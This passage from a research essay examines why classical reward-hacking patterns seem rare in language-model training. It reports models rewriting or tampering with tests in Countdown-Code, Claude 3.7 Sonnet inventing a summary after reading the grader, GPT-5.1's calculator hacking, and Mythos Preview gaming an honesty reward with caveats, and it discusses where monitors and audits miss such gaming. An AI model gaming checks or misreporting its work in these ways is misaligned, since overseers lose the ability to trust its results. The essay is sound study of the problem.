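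It is also unclear why a weight of 0.05 was enough. If the exploit started with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the formula above gives a penalty of at least 0.46, well below the exploit's reward of 3. GRPO rescales rewards, but in a group with only passes and fails the gap between them is always at least two standard deviations, so the gain still exceeds the minimum penalty. The actual penalty could be much higher if the model's wording also drifted in other ways. Otherwise, the penalty probably worked by slowing learning, so that the model did not find the exploit or build on it within 200 updates.

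The last row of the table supports this explanation. There, Zhao and colleagues measured the KL penalty only on responses the model gave without a system prompt. Hacking under the training prompt was not directly penalized, yet it almost disappeared, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. They suggest that the method gives reinforcement learning fewer chances to sample and reinforce the exploit. Hacking still stayed at or below 0.7% under the ordinary prompts when the weight was lowered to 0.01.

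If a KL penalty mainly delays discovery, it might fail in a longer run or in a model that has already learned the exploit. Zhao and colleagues did not report testing either case. The penalty is less likely to prevent reward loops, because the reward from a loop can keep growing while the penalty stays modest. The models that padded their solutions with empty steps did so while training under a KL penalty.

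### Knowing what the designer wants

Understanding a task can keep a model away from an exploit only if it changes what the model tries, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the model understood that it was cheating. The understanding claim is still the most intuitive one, since the agent in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, while any current language model could explain why a boat should finish the course.

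Telling a model not to hack may make little difference once training has reinforced an exploit. Zhao and colleagues gave their trained model a system prompt that asked it to solve problems normally and "not resort to reward hacking". The model had not hacked at all before training, but with this prompt it hacked 53.6% of the time after training, slightly more often than under the prompt used in training.

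An exploit can even depend on the model's understanding. In one task that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used, a model had to complete several assignments, but the file describing one of them was empty. In the published transcript, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing. It read the grading program, which checked only the format of the answer, and invented a summary in that format. A random agent would be very unlikely to produce such an answer, because doing so requires understanding both the task and the grader.

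Gaming rose after training that makes models better at reasoning in all four model pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, which counts against the idea that a better grasp of tasks reduces gaming. The increase was smallest in the OLMo pair, whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, and was at least 56% in the other three. The later models also more often stated facts that make gaming possible, such as that they could score well on a task without knowing what it was. The researchers warn that the earlier models may have made the same inferences without writing them down.

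Having a trained model reason more did not reduce gaming overall either. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one task on which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models, however, had their highest gaming rate, or tied it, with reasoning turned off.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, suggest why understanding and gaming might grow together. They argue that training on an imperfect reward teaches a model, before any hacking is visible, to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the grader will accept it. A model with both skills can tell where the grader's verdict differs from what the designer intended, which helps it find exploits as much as avoid them.

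Clear instructions can reduce gaming in finished models. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each task, gaming fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a low rate. It fell almost to zero in the sales task but much less in the programming tasks. Designers can only prohibit exploits they have thought of, though, and the classical failures became famous because nobody had anticipated them.

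Instructions can be unreliable during training as well. Prime Intellect told its 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals, and the rewarded word "silver" took over after 41 steps instead of 64. The post suggests that mentioning metals made the model more likely to write "silver". But a prompt that permitted the model to optimise for any scoring pattern also sped up the takeover, to 51 steps. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the same prompt prevented the takeover for all 100 steps. The results are so inconsistent that the differences may be largely chance.

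### Which exploit comes first?

The evidence on all three claims suggests that pretraining may determine which exploits models find, rather than keeping them away from exploits in general. A competent model quickly finds the easiest source of reward. A model pretrained on a lot of software can recognize a test file and change it, so tampering with a grader may be the easiest exploit available to it.

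*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. In its environment, a model must combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two files, one containing the problem and one containing the test. The model can therefore pass by solving the problem, by changing the problem to an easier one, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

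They first trained eight off-the-shelf models with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic even though the loophole stayed open the whole time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and family as the Coder model, was among those six, which suggests that extra exposure to code makes test tampering easier to find. (Khalifa and colleagues also point to the Coder model's higher cheating rate on a separate programming benchmark after training, but 41% against 38% is not much of a difference.)

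They then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions (fewer than 190) contained a hack. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any condition.

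This is also the strongest support for the rarity claim. The reward and the loophole were the same in both cases, and whether the model cheated depended on fewer than 190 examples. Another experiment kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of them with hacks. In all three small models tested, cheating rose most slowly with the 5% mixture. A model's prior can therefore keep it away from an exploit for a whole training run, but the protection is specific to that exploit, and a small amount of contaminated data can remove it. The protection also varies between models for reasons nobody has identified. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, hardly cheated even after training on the hacks.

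The prior also affected how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating without any examples, changed the target number to one it could reach and never edited the test. The two models differ in size as well as in what they had seen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. But both exploits earned exactly the same reward, so something else must have determined which one each model used.

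Once a model has learned one exploit, training may not reinforce another. Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering with the test and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of using some stranger exploit, and both earn full marks. The model will almost certainly find the tampering first. When every rollout in a group passes by tampering, all the advantages are zero. If the stranger exploit then appeared, it would earn the same score as the tampering, so training would not reinforce it. A developer would see only tampering with tests, which matches what developers report, but this would not show that pretraining had made the other exploit impossible.

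This explanation works only where the exploits earn equal rewards. If a reward loop earned more than a passed test, training would still favor switching to the loop once the model found one, even if the model had already learned to tamper.

### How to isolate the prior

No published experiment has varied a language model's prior while training it in an environment that contains a classical exploit. A language model trained from random weights would not be a useful comparison, because it would write random text and almost never make a legal move. *Countdown-Code* is a better template because it changes a small part of what the model has seen and keeps everything else the same.

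Researchers could test for reward loops on a text version of a race track where looping earns more than driving laps, which it does not in *Boat Race*. They would fine-tune several copies of one model on demonstrations of good laps until all of them drove equally well. For some copies, a small share of the demonstrations, say 0.1%, 1% or 5%, would show the loop instead. Every copy would then go through the same reinforcement learning on the track's reward, without a KL penalty and with several random seeds. A small network trained from scratch on the same track would serve as a baseline without any prior.

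If the copies that had never seen the loop kept driving laps while the others learned to circle, rarity would be protective, and the experiment would show how much contamination it takes to remove that protection. If all of them ended up circling, pretraining would at most have delayed the loop. Repeating the runs with a KL penalty would separately measure the effect of restraint, and telling half of the models what the race is for would separately measure the effect of understanding.

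The researchers could then add a score file that the models can edit. If the models edited the file instead of circling, and went back to circling once the file was locked, the older exploit would have been absent only because an easier one was available.

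## Would a recurrence have been noticed and reported?

The form of the reward, the training environments and the pretraining prior could all help explain why the old patterns are rare in language models. But the evidence that they are rare is mostly an absence of reports. A pattern could occur and go unreported because nobody noticed it, because someone noticed it and just fixed the environment, or because the company kept it private.

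### Two kinds of record

Anyone who watches a few seconds of video can see that the CoastRunners boat isn't racing. A reward loop in text is harder to spot, because one unnecessary step in a solution looks like thoroughness, and someone who reads a single response has no reason to suspect that training rewarded the extra step.

Krakovna's list of striking failures leaves out the uneventful runs, so it probably makes the classical patterns look more common than they were. The record of language-model training probably makes them look rarer than they are, because most rollouts are private and there are far too many to read. The experiments behind *SimHack* used only two small models but produced more than 19.3 million rollouts, which would take one person almost 37 years to read at one per minute without a break.

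Developers therefore rely on automatic monitors, which work best on behaviour that somebody already expects. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, describes one such case. SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks taken from real projects, had a fault that left later versions of each project, including the correct repair, in the project's history. In a training experiment with Qwen3-32B, the model tended to look up these later versions. The developers measured this by counting keywords such as "git log --all", a command that lists a project's whole history. Such a count is useful and easy to make, but it would never reveal a reward loop.

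### Repairs before publication

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a developer deals with faulty training environments. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A human had to judge each flagged environment, and reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". *SimHack* cites this statement but refers to "environment loopholes" instead of misconfigurations. The original wording is broader, since a misconfigured environment may be broken without being exploitable.

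In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after repairs. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

At least one of the flagged environments could easily have contained a classical pattern, such as a reward loop or a badly chosen step cost. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by type, so we can't tell whether any did.

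One episode from February 2026 was reported in some detail. During reinforcement learning of a model called Mythos Preview, the model began to write notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. Outsiders testing the finished model would have had little chance of discovering what happened in those three days.

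The caveats may be the closest thing to a reward loop that any developer has disclosed from production training. If every extra caveat raised the honesty score, the model could collect reward repeatedly without becoming more honest. If the score depended only on whether a response contained a caveat, there was no loop. Anthropic doesn't explain how the score worked. Adding caveats to finished responses and rescoring them, as Gao and colleagues did with nonsense steps, would show whether each extra caveat raised the score.

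Developers can also fail to detect reward gaming. Anthropic says it noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking only late in training. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe.

### Calculator hacking

OpenAI disclosed a stranger case in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behavior reached users. OpenAI named it "calculator hacking" and classed it as a new form of reward hacking.

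In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to test a way of finding such surprises early. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a new one. An automated audit then searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimated how often each known kind occurred. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

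They report that this audit would have surfaced calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but they ran this part of the study after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, says in one place that the method "was able to surface" the behaviour before release and in another that it would have done so. The paper is the better guide, and in it they describe the result as limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour. According to the summary, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

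The forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong for the same behaviour. This was a stricter test because the researchers fixed their final predictions after the model's release but before they looked at the real data.

| Calculator hacking | Cases per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, observed | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, observed | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply from its GPT-5.2 level, but the rate more than tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect a mismatch in the software that generated the replies and have since corrected it.

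This error weakens the claim about early detection. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, an audit of 300,000 simulated replies would have found only about five cases at the forecast rate, compared with about 106 at the real rate. The researchers assume only that their audit of real conversations catches any new behaviour with at least ten cases. By that standard, the simulated audit could have missed calculator hacking.

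The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misalignment. What this rules out depends on the same assumption, that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of replies should appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, a new type of misalignment above that rate is therefore unlikely. But even a perfect audit of conversations with users would provide little evidence about a loop that a developer removed during training.

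Published totals can also hide a behaviour like this, because a total can fall while one kind of gaming becomes more common. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that deception in production traffic fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. That total combines reward hacking with invented facts, false claims about tools and several other things, and that part of the document doesn't mention calculator hacking.

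### The goblins

MIRI retells the story of the goblin habit, which also began to show in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how slowly the company recognised it. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

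The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The investigators then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. We would expect about 50% if the differences between the two groups did not affect the reward.

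This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and a reward for playfulness should score it higher. Adding goblin mentions to finished responses and scoring them again would be a cleaner test. OpenAI's account is still plausible, because mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

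OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit.

During the same months, Williams and colleagues were looking for new kinds of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations, and they list calculator hacking as the only significant one they know of. The goblins don't appear in their results, presumably because an odd figure of speech doesn't count as misalignment. A padded solution or an unnecessary tool call could go unreported for the same reason, if the people who find it treat it as a problem of style or efficiency.

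### Are these classical shaping errors?

In a classical shaping error, such as the circling bicycle, the agent earns reward for behavior that usually accompanies progress and learns to produce that behavior without making progress.

Calculator hacking fits this description well if one common explanation is right, that a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web. Browsing often helps a model answer a question, so a reward for browsing is like the bicycle's reward for moving toward its goal. Using the browser for arithmetic would then earn that reward without the research it was meant to encourage. But Williams and colleagues do not describe the reward, so we can't confirm the explanation from their paper. They also don't report that the model repeated the trick within a response, which a reward loop would require.

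The goblin case fits the pattern less closely. The Nerdy reward was meant to produce a style, so there was no goal for the model to fail to reach. The reward mistakenly favoured a superficial sign of playfulness. OpenAI describes a "feedback loop", but it ran from one round of training to the next, whereas the boat's loop ran within a single episode.

| Production case | What seems to have earned reward | Did repeating it earn more? | Resemblance to a classical shaping error |
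|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | Using the browser, if the usual explanation is right | Not reported | Close |
| Goblins | Creature words in playful answers | Not reported | Loose |
| Caveats in Mythos Preview | Disclaimers that look like honesty | Not reported, but "piling on" suggests it | Close, and possibly a reward loop |

So developers encounter errors of this general kind in production. All three cases involve rewards for how a response looks or how the model reached it, rather than a single check of the final answer.

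### Test tampering was secret too

Secrecy is a weak explanation for the absence, because test tampering happens in the same private training runs and we have many reports of it. If secrecy hid all kinds of gaming equally, it would reduce the number of reports but leave the proportions unchanged.

Suppose that reward loops made up a quarter of all gaming in production training and that developers had published twelve independent cases. If every kind of gaming were equally likely to be disclosed, the chance that none of the twelve was a loop would be

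0.75¹² ≈ 3%

If loops were only a fifth as likely to be disclosed as other gaming, they would make up 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about 6%, of the published cases. The chance of seeing none among twelve would be about 46%. Secrecy can therefore explain the absence of loops only if they are kept secret more often than tampering is.

Test tampering may be more likely to be reported than a loop like the one Gao and colleagues found. A model that has learned to tamper with tests can still be very capable, so the habit may survive into the released version, where outsiders can find it, just as users noticed the goblins before OpenAI explained them. Tampering also attracts attention because it looks like dishonesty, and several research groups have built tests for it. The loop ruins accuracy within one pass through the data, so a developer would notice the fall, correct the reward and probably regard the episode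 as ordinary debugging.

However, a loop that makes responses longer should be easier to notice than tampering, because developers routinely monitor response length. The company that published an essay about goblins also seems unlikely to suppress a report of a model padding its mathematics with emoji. Developers sometimes report even behaviours they have already removed. For example, Anthropic described the caveats in Mythos Preview after removing the behaviour during training.

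Open research is better evidence than anything the companies publish. Academic groups often publish their training curves, and they have a reason to show a failure if their paper offers a remedy. When such groups rewarded models with the sum of their step scores, they found loops and reported them. Many others have rewarded models for a single checked answer and published the curves, and the repetition they describe earned no reward in itself. The form of the reward can explain this difference, whereas secrecy can't. But academic models are mostly small and their training runs short, so these results may not carry over to the largest models.

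### How much should silence count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far an absence of reports should lower our belief that something happened. Let p be the probability, before looking for reports, that a reward loop occurred in at least one production run. Let d be the chance that we would have heard of it if it had. Assuming that nobody reports a loop that didn't happen, the probability after finding no report is

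p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p at 50% and d at 80%, this is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17%. With d at 10%, it is 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%, so the lack of reports barely lowers the probability from 50%.

| Belief before looking | After no report, if disclosure is likely (80%) | After no report, if disclosure is unlikely (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 78% |

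If a developer has a 60% chance of noticing a loop, a 50% chance of recognising it as reward gaming and a 33% chance of publishing it, the chance that we hear of it is about 10%. For a loop that a company repaired in the middle of a run, this seems closer to the truth than 80%. The chance should be much higher for a loop that survived into a widely used model, because users would see the results.

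The lack of reports is stronger evidence against loops being *common*. If there had been 20 separate cases, each with a 10% chance of disclosure, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Someone who initially thought 20 cases and no cases equally likely should, after hearing of none, put the probability of 20 cases at about 11%.

This calculation treats the 20 disclosure decisions as independent, but a few companies with similar policies make most of them. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that no company publishes any cases, and a 50% chance that each case has a 20% chance of disclosure. The average chance per case is still 10%, but the chance of hearing nothing about 20 cases rises to about 51%. After hearing nothing, the probability that the 20 cases occurred is still about 34%.

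These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the chance of disclosure. They suggest that the lack of reports is fair evidence that reward loops aren't a routine problem in production training, but weak evidence that they have never occurred there. The caveats in Mythos Preview may describe such a loop.

### Records that would settle it

The most useful record would be a count of reward-gaming cases by type and by environment. For each type of environment, a developer would state how many it used, whether they gave rewards or penalties during an episode, and whether they contained a physics simulator. It would also list the exploits found, including those in environments it repaired or dropped. A count of zero loops means very little without the number of environments in which a loop was possible.

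Suppose a developer used a monitor to check 300 environments with step rewards and found no loops. A standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true share of environments with loops at about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the monitor catches only half of all loops, the limit doubles to 2%. The developer could estimate the fraction it misses by planting known examples, such as padded solutions, among ordinary rollouts and counting how many it flags.

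Some of this information must already exist. To study the effects of reward hacking, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had judged exploitable. Sorting those environments, and the ones the company flagged during its April freeze, by exploit mechanism would take modest effort.

Outside the companies, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide an example of the format. They compare gaming across several kinds of task and name the models they tested. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models had the lowest. They tested finished models, so a similar table for training runs would also have to record what each run rewarded.

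The *SimHack* researchers plan to release their training records, including individual rollouts. Their "hacking" label covers only the loophole they left open, so a failed attempt that showed an unexpected pattern would count as "other". Other researchers could apply new labels to the rollouts, but they would be unlikely to find a reward loop, because those runs reward only code that compiles and passes a check, and repeating either earns nothing more. Similar records from agents trained with step rewards or turn penalties would be more informative.
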